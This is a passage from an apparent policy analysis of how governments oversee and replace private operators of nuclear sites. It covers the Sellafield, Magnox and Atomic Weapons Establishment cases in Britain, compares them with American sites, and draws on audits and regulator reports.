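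The small pool of bidders also weakens competition. At each of the NNSA's eight sites, at least one of the operator's owners also has a stake in the operator of another site. Honeywell, for example, owns the operators of Sandia and the Kansas City plant and is a partner in the operator of the Nevada site. Excluding a company from one site may therefore leave it in charge of another. But a company with several contracts has more to lose from a bad reputation, if officials consider its record at other sites when choosing between bids.

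Long contracts reduce the government's bargaining power. At Pantex, the NNSA is scheduled to decide in 2029, 2034 and 2039 whether to keep the operator. Under the older one-year options, it would have decided every year after the first five. If a serious accident happened in 2030, officials could cut the company's fee at once, but the next scheduled decision on an extension would be in 2034.

The agency could instead promise an operator another long term only after it has performed well, as it can at Pantex every five years. This gives managers time to plan and still makes the operator earn its extension. But the threat of non-renewal works only if the government has another company ready to take over and can complete the change. At Y-12, it has not completed the change in the six years since it first invited bids.

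## Ending a contract early: Sellafield and Magnox

In January 2015 the British government announced it would end its contract with the private consortium in charge of Sellafield, the country's largest and most hazardous nuclear site. Two years later it decided to do the same at 12 smaller sites, known together as Magnox. Cleanup at Sellafield was late and over budget, and the Magnox contract no longer matched the work. Neither decision followed an accident. In both cases the state took over the company that ran the sites, and the company kept its staff and nuclear licence.

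### What the parent body owned

Both contracts used the parent body model, in which a private consortium temporarily owned the company that ran a site. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body set up in 2005 to clean up Britain's civil nuclear sites, introduced it to bring in private-sector leadership. The National Audit Office's *Managing risk reduction at Sellafield* (2012), a report by the body that audits public spending for Parliament, describes how the parties divided the work at Sellafield:

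| Body | Role at Sellafield under the consortium |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Decommissioning Authority | Owned the site, set the strategy, reimbursed costs and paid fees |
| Sellafield Ltd | Held the nuclear licence, employed the staff and ran the site |
| Nuclear Management Partners | Owned the shares in Sellafield Ltd, chose its executives and received dividends |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Licensed Sellafield Ltd and enforced the rules on nuclear safety |

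Only Sellafield Ltd could legally make operational decisions about the site. The NDA changed the company's owner instead of replacing the company, which avoided the potentially long process of licensing a new operator.

As in the United States, the consortium put little of its own money at risk. In the year to March 2012, the NDA reimbursed Sellafield Ltd for £1.6 billion of costs and expected to pay it about £54 million in fees. Part of the fee was fixed, and the company earned the rest mainly by saving money and reaching project milestones. It passed £44 million on to the consortium as dividends. The NDA also paid £28 million that year for executives and specialists on loan from the consortium's member companies.

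The agreement with the consortium could last 17 years. The NDA could first choose to renew it or let it lapse in March 2014, after about five years. Renewal could be automatic if Sellafield Ltd met certain minimum standards, including achieving at least 80 percent of its planned savings. The NDA could also end the agreement at any time with 12 months' notice, without proving that anyone was at fault, which lawyers call "termination for convenience".

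### Nuclear Management Partners, 2008 to 2015

In November 2008, the NDA appointed Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of the engineering companies URS and AMEC and the French nuclear company AREVA, to run Sellafield. The site had about 1,400 buildings, some dating from the 1940s. The worst hazards were four ponds and silos where earlier operators had left fuel and radioactive waste, often without recording exactly what they were storing. These ponds and silos were deteriorating, so any delay in emptying them prolonged the risk of a leak.

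In 2012 the National Audit Office examined the 14 largest construction projects, most of which would help Sellafield Ltd retrieve, treat or store waste. Twelve of them achieved less than planned between May 2011 and March 2012. Over the same period, the projects' total estimated cost rose by £0.9 billion. The auditors blamed poor project design and delivery by Sellafield Ltd and weak supervision by the NDA.

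The NDA had confirmed £425 million of savings, and the site was reprocessing more spent fuel each year. The auditors thought it was too early to judge whether the consortium was good value. But the test for renewal weighted savings heavily, and Sellafield Ltd expected to pass it even though nearly all its largest projects were behind schedule.

The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) renewed the consortium's agreement to manage Sellafield Ltd in September 2013. In the NDA's written evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, its chief executive, John Clarke, admitted that performance had "not yet met our expectations". He argued that the consortium had made progress in difficult conditions and should build on its experience. The NDA had considered finding a new consortium or managing Sellafield Ltd itself, and Clarke said it could still do either by giving a year's notice.

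A second audit in October 2013, a month after the renewal, found that the NDA's checks gave "moderate assurance" that the reported savings were real, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Sellafield site* (2015). The NDA expected savings of £691 million against a target of £699 million. It had lowered the target from £796 million when it stopped rewarding savings on the old ponds and silos, where it wanted faster progress more than lower costs.

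The Public Accounts Committee was not persuaded. In *Sellafield contract extended despite spiralling costs and poor performance* (2014), its chair, Margaret Hodge, complained of big delays and "huge cost overruns". The committee also asked why the country needed a parent body that took on so little risk.

In March 2014, a month after the committee's report, the NDA began a review of how it ran Sellafield. It narrowed ten options to three: keep the consortium and try to improve it, hold a competition for a new one, or take over Sellafield Ltd and hire private companies as suppliers. The third option scored best on every criterion, and ministers approved it in January 2015. The National Audit Office later listed the decision as a result of its own work and the committee's. The timing supports that claim, although the NDA said it had already been considering alternatives.

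### Poor performance or an unsuitable model

Ed Davey, the energy secretary, told MPs that the reason for the change was the model, not the consortium's performance. He said performance had improved significantly since the renewal and gave the example of a new plant for treating radioactive sludge, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2015), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In his view, the model did not suit a site where nobody could specify the work in advance. He thought it was working well at Dounreay, a former reactor research site in Scotland where the work was easier to define.

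Sellafield's problems predated the consortium. Between 1994 and 2008, the site's operator spent more than £500 million on a waste treatment plant before discovering that the design could not treat the waste safely. The contract also gave the consortium little reason to fear delays. In the year when the estimated cost of the largest projects rose by £0.9 billion, Sellafield Ltd's fee was only £19 million below the maximum. A contract that made the consortium pay for overruns might not have worked either, because companies would have charged a very high price to accept risks that nobody could measure.

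Uncertainty does not excuse all of Sellafield Ltd's poor performance. Past projects at Sellafield had exceeded their estimates by between 10 and 117 percent, yet the company allowed for overruns of no more than 13.5 percent on its major projects. In July 2014 the NDA's board rejected the company's new long-term plan as unacceptable. By December the estimated cost of one waste plant had doubled in 15 months to £2.7 billion, and its completion date had moved from 2020 to 2026. Davey was right that the company had improved, but the improvement was limited. In the 2014–15 financial year its costs were slightly below plan and its work was closer to schedule, though still behind.

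By blaming the model, the government also avoided arguing with the consortium over who was at fault. Ending the contract cost the NDA only about £430,000.

In 2020 the NDA announced that it would also take over Dounreay and Britain's main repository for low-level waste. According to the National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024), the NDA had noticed that private owners tended to bring useful changes early on and fewer later. The contracts also made it harder for sites to share ideas and expertise. These problems could arise even where the work was easy to define.

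### How the Magnox competition went wrong

Magnox is a type of British reactor named after the magnesium alloy around its fuel. In 2012 the NDA opened a competition to choose one consortium to clean up ten Magnox power stations and two nuclear research sites. The contract would last 14 years and be worth up to £6.2 billion.

Four groups submitted final bids, and officials scored them against more than 700 criteria. On 31 March 2014 the NDA announced that Cavendish Fluor Partnership had won with 86.48 percent. A team of Bechtel and Energy Solutions, the company already running the ten power stations, came second with 85.42 percent.

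Energy Solutions sued the NDA in April 2014. It had missed the short "standstill" period in which, under the procurement rules, a claim would have stopped the NDA from signing the contract. It could therefore only seek damages, and the NDA signed with Cavendish Fluor in September while the case continued. An American bid protest usually delays the winner, but here Cavendish Fluor started work and the government risked having to pay Energy Solutions later.

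The High Court ruled against the NDA in July 2016. The National Audit Office's *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's Magnox contract* (2017) summarises the judgment. Some criteria were pass-or-fail, and a bidder could be excluded for leaving out specific details, such as graphics. Officials realised that Cavendish Fluor should have failed on this basis and manipulated the scores to keep it in the competition. They also kept as few records as possible, knowing that a losing bidder might sue. The officials told the auditors they had thought they were allowed to adjust the scores.

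The court therefore decided that the NDA had chosen the wrong bidder under its own rules. This did not mean that Cavendish Fluor was less safe or less competent than its rivals.

Six reviews had missed the problem. The NDA's internal auditors twice gave the competition a "green" rating after checking 5 to 10 percent of the process. Outside reviewers rated it "green" or "amber-green" in four three-day reviews, but never examined whether officials had scored the bids lawfully. The NDA's law firm wrote that it knew of no reason not to appoint Cavendish Fluor, provided officials followed its advice.

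In March 2017 the NDA agreed to pay Energy Solutions £85 million and Bechtel £12.3 million, including their legal costs. It had estimated that losing to Energy Solutions alone could cost £182 million to £208 million. The National Audit Office put the total cost of the failed contract at more than £122 million, including the NDA's own legal fees, outside advice and staff time. Two weeks after ministers announced the settlements, the Supreme Court ruled that losing bidders should receive damages only for a "sufficiently serious" breach. The ruling might not have helped the NDA, because the High Court had already found its breaches serious enough.

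### Why the winner lost the contract too

The decision to end Cavendish Fluor's contract came from a mistake about how much work the sites needed. The lawsuit was a separate matter and was not the legal reason for the decision.

The NDA wanted a "target-cost" contract, under which the operator's fee would rise if it spent less than an agreed amount and fall if it spent more. To set a fair target, both sides had to know the condition of the sites. The NDA told all bidders to use its assumptions, but it had not independently checked them for 10 of the 12 sites. It had also moved some staff from checking the existing operator's progress reports to helping run the competition.

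When Cavendish Fluor took over, it found that six sites were behind schedule. Bradwell, a power station in Essex, was four years behind. The contract allowed a year for both sides to correct the assumptions and agree a new target. Cavendish Fluor eventually submitted 95 requests for changes that affected the cost. By March 2017 the estimated cost had risen from the £3.8 billion in its bid to £6.0 billion:

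- About £1.2 billion came from the NDA's overoptimistic assumptions about the sites.
- Another £0.7 billion was for waste and asbestos that nobody could measure before the work began.
- The remaining £0.3 billion was for work that Cavendish Fluor should have noticed when it visited the sites. The NDA agreed to pay for this work but not to pay a fee on it.

The NDA never established how much of the unexpected work came from its own errors and how much from poor performance by the previous operators. In March 2017 its internal auditors warned that it might have paid for work that the previous contractor had wrongly reported as finished. The NDA had still not investigated when the National Audit Office published its report that October.

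Lawyers told the NDA that the contract had changed so much since the competition that other companies might be able to challenge it. Cavendish Fluor was now doing a much larger job than the one those companies had bid for. In January 2017 the lawyers advised that the risk of a challenge was significant. In March the NDA's board decided to end the contract nine years early, which the government blamed on a "significant mismatch" between the contract and the work.

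Cavendish Fluor's performance was not the official reason for ending the Magnox contract early, although the company and the NDA had been in dispute. In April 2016 the NDA had sent the company a formal notice of defective performance over late and inadequate change requests. The company rejected the notice. The only remedy left in the contract was to end it, but the NDA's executives did not want to because they thought the company was making good progress at the sites.

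### The price of leaving Magnox

While it prepared to take over, the NDA needed Cavendish Fluor to keep working, so it negotiated a replacement contract that ran until 31 August 2019, with two years' notice. Under the new terms, the NDA reimbursed the company's costs and paid a fee of up to £152 million for the five years from 2014. The fee included about £20 million for ending the contract early, half of which depended on the company's help with the handover. In return, the company gave up its legal claims for the period up to August 2017.

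Cavendish Fluor received £143 million, or 94 percent of the maximum, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress report* (2020). It completed 93 percent of the planned work by value. Bradwell became the first Magnox station to be sealed for decades of "care and maintenance", which allows the radiation to fall before final demolition. The company also removed nearly all the spent fuel from the last station that still had any, which the nuclear regulator considered an important reduction in hazard.

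The high fee is weaker evidence of good performance than it appears. Three-quarters of it depended on milestones for which the company could be paid even if it reached them late. Only 3 percent depended on the condition of the sites when the company left, and it fully met 45 of the 97 targets for site condition. The NDA also delayed approving asbestos work worth about £3 million in fees because it doubted some of the evidence of the work's quality. It approved the work three months after the company had left, but kept the right to reclaim fees for up to three years.

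In June 2016 the NDA estimated that Cavendish Fluor would earn £152 million over the 14 years of the original contract if costs overran as much as expected. The replacement contract offered the same amount for five years and less than half the work. The company did give up the chance to earn £291 million by meeting its target cost under the old terms. Experts advising the NDA found it hard to show that the new deal was good value, but they thought it was probably the best the NDA could get from such a weak position.

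| | Sellafield | Magnox |
|---|---|---|
| Private owner | Nuclear Management Partners | Cavendish Fluor Partnership |
| Contract began | November 2008 | September 2014 |
| Could have run until | March 2026 | 2028 |
| Early end announced | January 2015 | March 2017 |
| Public operation began | April 2016 | September 2019 |
| Estimated cost of ending early | £430,000 | £20 million |

### Cost and progress under public operation

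The clearest benefit of public operation is that the NDA no longer pays fees to private owners. In 2024 the National Audit Office put the saving across all the NDA's sites at about £170 million a year. About £140 million of this came from fees, and the other £30 million came from insurance that the NDA no longer buys because the government has agreed to cover certain risks itself. Taxpayers would therefore have to pay for any losses from those risks.

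Large projects at Sellafield have had mixed results. The expected cost of four that were under way in 2018 has since risen by £1.15 billion. Most of the newer ones were on course to meet their plans in 2024, though they were still years from completion. The main exception was a replacement for a laboratory more than 70 years old, where staff test samples of waste and plutonium. Sellafield Ltd paused the project in 2024 after spending about £265 million.

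Sellafield Ltd has made physical progress with the old ponds and silos. In 2015 the two silo programmes were still at the design stage, but by December 2023 workers had begun removing waste from all four facilities. However, the forecast dates for emptying them kept moving back, much as they had under the consortium. Between the 2011 and 2014 plans, the dates for emptying the two silos moved back by 10 and 14 years. Between 2018 and 2024, the dates for substantially emptying three of the four facilities moved back by 6 to 13 years, partly because of the pandemic.

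One of the silos leaks about 2,100 litres of contaminated water a day and may keep leaking until at least the late 2040s. Sellafield Ltd and its regulators believe this poses a low risk to workers and the public. Workers retrieved 23 boxes of waste from the silo in the year to March 2024, and the company hopes to retrieve 546 a year by the mid-2030s.

These delays have persisted, which suggests that private ownership was not their main cause. The waste is still hard to identify and reach, whoever owns the company.

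Much less evidence is available for Magnox. In 2020 the National Audit Office thought it was too early to judge the new arrangement, and its 2024 audit concentrated on Sellafield. The estimated cost of preparing the Magnox sites for care and maintenance, adjusted for inflation, rose from £5.6 billion in August 2017 to £7.5 billion in July 2019. This increase came before the state took over, so public operation did not cause it.

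### Safety under public operation

Auditors concentrated on cost and delay when they examined the consortium's years at Sellafield. They did not publish accident rates that would allow a direct comparison with the years since 2016. However, their 2024 findings show that public operation can create its own safety problems.

In 2021 Sellafield Ltd agreed with the Treasury to cut 2,500 jobs by 2031, but it had no plan showing that it could do so without harm. The following year its own safety team raised serious concerns about the loss of skills. Staff shortages increasingly forced the company to close buildings, which affected safety, and workers did less maintenance. In late 2023 the company decided to put its ability to do the work ahead of the promised cuts. The pressure to save money had come from the government this time, rather than from private owners who earned fees from savings.

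The regulator's record does not suggest that it became more lenient towards Sellafield Ltd once the state owned the company. In 2000 it set legally binding deadlines for making the old waste safe, the earliest of them in 2009. By 2012, when the consortium owned the company, the work was forecast to finish 7 to 13 years late. The Office for Nuclear Regulation chose not to prosecute and worked with the company to reduce the hazard as soon as practicable.

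In 2024 the regulator did prosecute Sellafield Ltd, for three cybersecurity offences committed between 2019 and 2023. It had formally raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity in 2021. The company pleaded guilty and was fined £332,500, a tiny amount for a site that spends £2.7 billion a year. Because Sellafield Ltd is publicly funded, taxpayers bear the cost rather than private shareholders. The two decisions concern very different failures, so they are weak evidence of whether the site became more or less safe.

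In June 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found that Sellafield Ltd had missed most of its annual targets for removing waste from several buildings, according to World Nuclear News' *UK parliament committee calls for speedier Sellafield clean-up*. The committee also warned that deteriorating buildings and equipment were making the site "increasingly unsafe", according to Baker's *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns*.

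The regulator's report for April to September 2026 describes several near misses. In one, the main and backup air supplies to a worker's protective suit both failed, and staff had to evacuate. In another, lead shielding blocks fell about six metres (Shield, 2026, *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report*). Staff also found a damaged container of "special nuclear material", a category that includes plutonium. Six months of incidents cannot show a trend, and a site that reports near misses openly may be safer than one that hides them.

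The private companies that now build Sellafield's major projects have a better record, at least by the NDA's own account. *Seven years of progress for Sellafield’s major project delivery partnership* (Gannon, 2026) reports that by May 2026 they had worked more than 10 million hours without a reportable incident. But this figure covers only the roughly 1,300 people on those projects and, like the injury figures at Los Alamos, is a poor measure of the risk of a serious release.

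### What a government needs before it can take over

The NDA could make little use of its right to end the Sellafield contract until it had another way to run the site. In 2013 it considered taking over but decided to keep the consortium. Its legal right to leave had not changed a year later, but by then it had compared the alternatives in detail and prepared a plan. Davey refused to approve the change until the plan dealt with the risks of the handover.

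Ending a contract early can be expensive even with a break clause, as the Magnox case shows. The NDA could end the Magnox contract for convenience, as it could at Sellafield, but it needed two more years of work from Cavendish Fluor and wanted to avoid another lawsuit. The company could therefore ask for more than the Sellafield consortium received.

The use of licensed companies made the physical handover fairly simple. At Sellafield, the NDA took back the shares, and about 10,000 employees kept their jobs and conditions. They also kept the same employer, unlike employees at an American site that changes hands. The consortium's executives were to leave gradually over the following six months. The Ministry of Defence later took its weapons sites into public ownership in a similar way.

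The government also needs enough of its own staff who understand the sites. In March 2012 the NDA had 276 permanent employees to oversee 19 sites, while Sellafield Ltd alone had more than 9,000. Before taking over Magnox, the NDA hired new directors for nuclear operations and commercial matters. It also expanded its contract team from 18 people to 34, nearly half of them consultants. It still had to borrow three people from site monitoring for six months to keep up with the paperwork.

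In June 2023, seven years after the NDA took over Sellafield, the regulator wrote that the NDA should do more to support Sellafield Ltd and hold it to account for safety and security. That year the company overpaid its staff £2.1 million in bonuses after managers treated one missed target as met and ignored another. The NDA and some of the company's directors had objected, but the company paid before the matter was resolved. The chief executive and four other senior managers have since left.

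The arrangement that made the takeover easy also causes part of the difficulty, because the subsidiary's board is legally responsible for the site and the NDA cannot simply run it from headquarters. A 2021 government review found that the NDA and its companies disagreed about how much independence the companies needed to meet their legal duties, including whether they should control their own pay.

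## Taking a weapons laboratory into public ownership: the Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain designs, makes and dismantles its nuclear warheads at two sites in Berkshire, Aldermaston and Burghfield, which form the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). Private consortia ran the sites from 1993 until July 2021, when the Ministry of Defence took over the company that operates them. The method was much the same as at Sellafield. Regulators and auditors have had more than five years to report on the results of the change.

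### From civil servants to contractors

Civil servants ran the establishment until Parliament passed the *Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991*. The act allowed the defence secretary to hire a company to do the work and to transfer the staff to that company without treating them as redundant. It also let the government pay for a contractor's liabilities from warhead work. The act did not require the company to be private, and one section covered the costs of one wholly owned by the government.

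Hunting-BRAE took over the running of the Atomic Weapons Establishment in 1993 under a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement. In 1999 AWE Management won a competition for a 25-year contract, according to the defence secretary, Wallace (2020). By 2020 the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin owned 51 percent of AWE Management, while the engineering company Jacobs and the outsourcing company Serco each owned 24.5 percent.

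AWE Management ran the sites through AWE plc, whose ordinary shares it owned. AWE plc employed the staff and held the nuclear site licences, while the ministry kept the land and buildings. The government also had what DW's *UK to retake direct control of nuclear warheads site* calls a "golden share", which typically lets a government block certain decisions, such as a sale, without owning the rest of a company.

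### Fines and closer inspection

Courts fined AWE plc for three accidents at Aldermaston that happened while AWE Management owned it:

| Date | Accident | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | A fireball burned an employee's face | £200,000 in 2013 |
| June 2017 | An electrical accident injured an employee | £1 million in 2018 |
| June 2019 | Electricity flashed over near a contractor, who escaped injury | £660,000 in 2020 |

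The first employee received £2,500 in compensation, according to the BBC's *AWE fined £200,000 for safety breach over 2010 Aldermaston fire*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) investigated the two electrical accidents. Its *AWE prosecution reaction* (2018) and *AWE pleads guilty to health and safety offence* (2020) both state that there was no radiological risk. These two cases are therefore better evidence of how AWE controlled everyday industrial hazards than of how it handled nuclear material.

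The 2019 accident happened because AWE had given the contractor a form stating that the electricity was disconnected, when a live 415-volt connection still ran into the switch room. He dropped his chisel and jumped clear in time, according to the BBC's *AWE fined over contract worker's 415-volt 'near miss'*. The accident came only two years after the previous electrical accident, and before the ministry had decided to end the contract.

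ONR also put both sites under "enhanced regulatory attention", inspecting them more closely than usual. Burghfield stayed at that level for about eight years because of problems with safety and workplace culture, according to Newbury Today's *Burghfield AWE out of 'enhanced regulatory attention' after improvements*. Aldermaston was added in 2013 because its facilities were ageing and construction of their replacements was late.

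### The cost of Mensa

The largest of the late projects was Mensa, a new building at Burghfield where staff would assemble and take apart warheads. By 2020 the ministry expected it to cost £1.8 billion, which was £1.07 billion more than planned, and to open in 2023, more than six years late. The Public Accounts Committee's *Defence Nuclear Infrastructure* (2020) attributed nearly £400 million of the extra cost to starting construction before the requirements or design were clear. Some specifications were also excessive, including those for the blast doors.

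AWE received additional fees for some of the delay to Mensa. The ministry had postponed work to save money in the short term, and the contract counted the postponed spending as a saving. The ministry also kept paying management fees during the delay. Both sets of fees contributed to a cost increase of £97 million.

Taxpayers paid for all the overruns, including those of subcontractors. The committee told the ministry to stop writing contracts that claimed to transfer risk to private companies when the transfer was "illusory". Officials accepted that nuclear risks were usually too large for a company to carry and that the state would bear them whoever owned the sites. They could not explain why the ministry had taken so long to identify Mensa's problems between 2013 and 2015, or why it had not learned from similar mistakes 30 years earlier.

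### How the ministry ended the contract

The ministry already owned the sites, so it needed only to end AWE Management's contract and acquire its shares in AWE plc. It did this in four steps:

1. On 1 July 2019 it triggered the contract's "successor arrangements" clause, which allowed it to consider other ways of managing AWE before the contract expired.
2. On 2 November 2020 Wallace told Parliament that AWE would return to direct government ownership.
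3. The ministry, AWE Management and AWE plc then managed the end of the contract and the handover together.
4. The contract ended on 30 June 2021, about four years early, and the ministry took over all the ordinary shares the next day.

An unnamed industry executive told Defense News that the ministry had also used a right to terminate for convenience, like the one in the Sellafield contract. The executive thought Lockheed Martin and its partners might be due compensation. Shares in Serco, one of the owners, fell by 12 percent after the announcement, according to Army Technology's *UK MOD takes back control of Atomic Weapons Establishment*.

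AWE plc became a non-departmental public body, which has its own board and legal identity but answers to ministers. UK Government Investments and the Ministry of Defence's *AWE PLC* (2021) sets out the new arrangement, which left much of the old one in place:

| Role | Before July 2021 | Since July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the sites | Ministry of Defence | Ministry of Defence |
| Owns the ordinary shares in AWE plc | AWE Management | Ministry of Defence |
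| Holds the site licences and employs the staff | AWE plc | AWE plc |
| Pays for the warhead work | Ministry of Defence, through a contract with AWE Management | Ministry of Defence, through a contract with AWE plc |

The ministry therefore became both AWE's owner and its main customer, and it gave the two roles to separate teams. A shareholder team oversees the company's management and holds its board to account. A senior official responsible for the warhead programme decides what work AWE should do and monitors its progress. The defence secretary appoints the chair and must approve the other directors. UK Government Investments (UKGI), which manages the government's stakes in companies, helped recruit the first board and runs the shareholder team jointly with the ministry, according to UKGI's *Atomic Weapons Establishment*.

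### The government's reasons

Safety was not among the reasons the government gave. The Ministry of Defence's *Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) Written Ministerial Statement* (2020) argued that the change would:

- make the ministry more agile in managing the nuclear deterrent
- give taxpayers better value for money
- simplify and strengthen the ministry's relationship with AWE plc
- make it easier to invest in AWE's workforce, technology and infrastructure.

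Wallace mentioned safety only as something to maintain, saying that safe and secure operation would remain the "overriding focus" during the handover and under the new management. He credited the old arrangement with bringing stability. A ministerial statement on the day of the transfer, republished by Parallel Parliament (2021), repeated the arguments about value for money and a stronger relationship. The industry executive insisted that the decision was "not performance related".

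These explanations were diplomatic, because the ministry needed the consortium's cooperation for another eight months and accusing it of poor performance could have started a dispute. When Wallace announced the decision, both sites were still under enhanced attention and AWE was facing prosecution over the 2019 accident. Safety may have influenced the review, but the ministry's published case for public ownership did not depend on it.

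### A warning from outside the government

Within days of the announcement, Tom Plant and Matthew Harries cast doubt on the diplomatic explanation for the decision in *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. They interpreted the decision as an admission that the contractor model was not working. The ministry had renegotiated the contract in 2016 to reward good performance and penalise delays, but the National Audit Office found in 2020 that even the revised terms were "not well suited" to long and complex construction projects. The ministry also complained that AWE did not supervise its subcontractors properly.

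Plant and Harries did not expect a change of owner to solve AWE's problems by itself, because the Ministry of Defence had caused some of them. Auditors had criticised the ministry for managing its own requirements badly. It had also lost so much nuclear expertise that it relied on staff on loan from AWE to oversee AWE's work. Ministers had repeatedly postponed a decision on a new warhead, which probably made it harder to settle what the new buildings were for. Plant and Harries suspected that the ministry had found it convenient to let the private owners take most of the blame.

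They argued that public ownership could be a first step, provided the government knew what it wanted from greater control and had a plan to get it. The ministry would have to become a better-informed customer, with stronger commercial and nuclear skills. They also expected AWE to become more open, because the Freedom of Information Act would apply to it for the first time and officials would find it harder to withhold figures as commercially confidential.

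### Safety since 2021

ONR returned Burghfield to routine attention in April 2022, nine months after the takeover. It based the decision on a sustained period of safe operation, so at least some of the improvement probably began under AWE Management. ONR did not expect to consider the same step for Aldermaston before the end of 2022, according to *AWE Burghfield out of special safety measures* (Hinman, 2022).

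Aldermaston did not return to routine regulatory attention until March 2025. ONR's *Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements* (2025) praised the site's leadership, decision-making and internal checks, and found its ageing facilities in better condition. This is the best evidence that safety improved under public ownership, since most of the improvement ONR was waiting for in 2022 must have come after the transfer. However, a private owner might have done the same. ONR credited the company's work and did not mention the change of owner.

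Aldermaston still had accidents during this period. In August 2024, workers assembling a unit for a test damaged an explosive component because they did not follow the handling procedures. That December, ONR (2024) served an improvement notice, a legal order to correct a safety failure, which required better planning and supervision at the Explosive Technology Centre. In its annual report for 2024–25, the year of the accident, AWE described its safety as "world class". The notice was still in force when ONR moved the whole site to routine attention. ONR closed the notice in August 2025, and ONR (2025) rated all its routine inspections between April and September that year as adequate.

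The inspections of 2026 have been more mixed. ONR uses green for satisfactory results and amber for shortfalls that call for improvement:

- In January it gave a green rating to the control of work in part of Burghfield's assembly centre, in ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Burghfield* (2026).
- In February it gave Aldermaston an amber rating for high-hazard radiography, which uses X-rays to examine objects. AWE was not properly managing the competence of the staff responsible, its risk assessments were inadequate and it had not taken the necessary steps to limit exposure to radiation, according to ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026).
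- In March the same part of the business received a green rating that covered electrical safety, the subject of two earlier prosecutions, in another *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026).
- In April an emergency exercise at Aldermaston earned an amber rating. Inspectors praised the command team but found weaknesses in the care of casualties and in gathering and keeping track of people at risk. AWE must demonstrate its mustering arrangements again, according to ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026) on the exercise.

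The February findings are the most troubling, because they concern workers' exposure to radiation and the supervision of dangerous work. ONR had demanded better supervision in the Explosive Technology Centre only a year earlier. Even so, ONR has not returned AWE to enhanced attention. Its report on a June inspection, *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026), still lists the company under routine attention in the plan for 2026–27.

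A construction worker also died on an AWE building project. ONR prosecuted the worker's employer, Balfour Beatty, which pleaded not guilty in March 2026 (ONR, 2026). Members of the Prospect union at AWE went on strike the same month, and ONR promised to stay in touch with the union's safety representatives during what it called a "period of uncertainty".

Prosecution counts are weak evidence that public ownership is safer, because there were only three fines in the earlier period, for accidents spread over nine years. Court cases also take time. The 2010 fire did not lead to a fine until 2013, so an accident in 2025 or 2026 might not have reached court yet.

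### Missing evidence for £6.1 billion

Public ownership has not fixed the ministry's financial management. The government's chief auditor qualified his opinion on the ministry's 2024–25 accounts, partly because the ministry could not provide enough evidence for £6.1 billion of AWE assets under construction. Some of the spending dated back to 2007 and was on Mensa and the Future Materials Campus, another large AWE project. The ministry had wrongly counted feasibility studies and other early work as part of a finished asset's value.

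In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), officials stressed that the problem did not involve nuclear material or buildings already in use. They had since found evidence for most of the balance but expected to write some of it off. Aneen Blackmore, the ministry's finance director, traced the failure partly to the 2021 transfer, which brought in complicated financial arrangements and old processes that the ministry had not tested properly.

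Much of the spending began under AWE Management, but the ministry had owned AWE for almost four years by the end of that financial year. This supports Plant and Harries's doubt that the ministry was equipped to run AWE better. In its June report, the committee called the failure "completely unacceptable", according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Fifth Report* (2026).

### More rights to information, but limited openness

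The prediction about transparency has come only partly true. In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Freedom of Information Act, issued a formal decision against AWE for not answering a request sent on 6 May. AWE said it had not received the request, but the website that sent it produced digital proof of sending it (Pashby, 2026, *WhatDoTheyKnow provides proof it sent Freedom Of Information request to AWE*). One unanswered request does not establish a pattern, and the requester could not have obtained such a decision when AWE was privately owned, because the act did not apply to it then.

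Parliament still struggles to scrutinise nuclear spending. Britain spent £10.9 billion on its nuclear forces and the organisations that support them in 2024–25, or 18 percent of the defence budget. The Public Accounts Committee complained that the ministry did not give Parliament "sufficient transparency" about this, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. At a hearing in March 2026, the committee's chair said there had been no real scrutiny of nuclear matters for two years. The ministry had taken that long to respond to a proposal for a special committee that could examine sensitive information.

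### Rebuilding Aldermaston

The government now plans to replace many of the facilities whose age worried ONR. It has committed £15 billion to the warhead programme at both sites. In October 2026 AWE was about to apply for planning permission to rebuild Aldermaston, a project about as complex as the 2012 London Olympics, according to *How much will the AWE Aldermaston build cost West Berkshire in consultants?* (Hinman, 2026). The local council expected to need outside specialists to assess the application.

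New buildings should be safer to work in than old ones, but constructing them creates other dangers. In October 2026 ONR's chief inspector reported that accident and incident rates across the nuclear industry were above their long-term average and that construction was a particular concern (nuclear-news, *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership*, 2026). The ministry told Parliament in 2020 that it had learned from Mensa not to start building without a finished design. It had already paused Pegasus, a planned facility for enriched uranium, for that reason.

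## What the nuclear cases and wider research show about whether oversight works

Both sites of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment returned to routine inspection after the state took over the company, but Los Alamos continued to have serious safety problems after both changes of operator. The table compares six of the American and British cases. The times run from the failure or, where problems built up gradually, from the first official warning or discovery.

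| Case | Failure | Who detected or exposed it | Main response | Time to a change of operator | Safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2004 | Laser injury; classified disks reported missing | Laboratory staff | Shutdown, then a competition planned since 2003 | 2 years | Fewer security incidents at first, but continuing nuclear safety problems |
| Y-12, 2012 | Break-in at a uranium store | Alarms, which nobody promptly checked | Dismissal of the guard company; fee cut | 2 years | Hands-off supervision largely unchanged in 2014 |
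| Los Alamos, 2014 | Burst waste drum | Radiation monitor at the repository | Fee cut of about 90 percent; loss of contract years | Almost 5 years | No release on the same scale, but repeated incidents with plutonium |
| Sellafield, 2012 | Late and costly cleanup | National auditors | Early end to the contract; public operation | Over 3 years | Waste removal under way, but still behind schedule |
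| Magnox, 2014 | Sites in worse condition than officials believed | The incoming operator | Early end to the contract; public operation | 5 years | Too early to judge in 2020 |
| Atomic Weapons Establishment, 2013 | Ageing buildings, late construction and accidents | Nuclear regulator and auditors | Closer inspection, fines, then public ownership | 8 years | Routine inspection at both sites by 2025; mixed results in 2026 |

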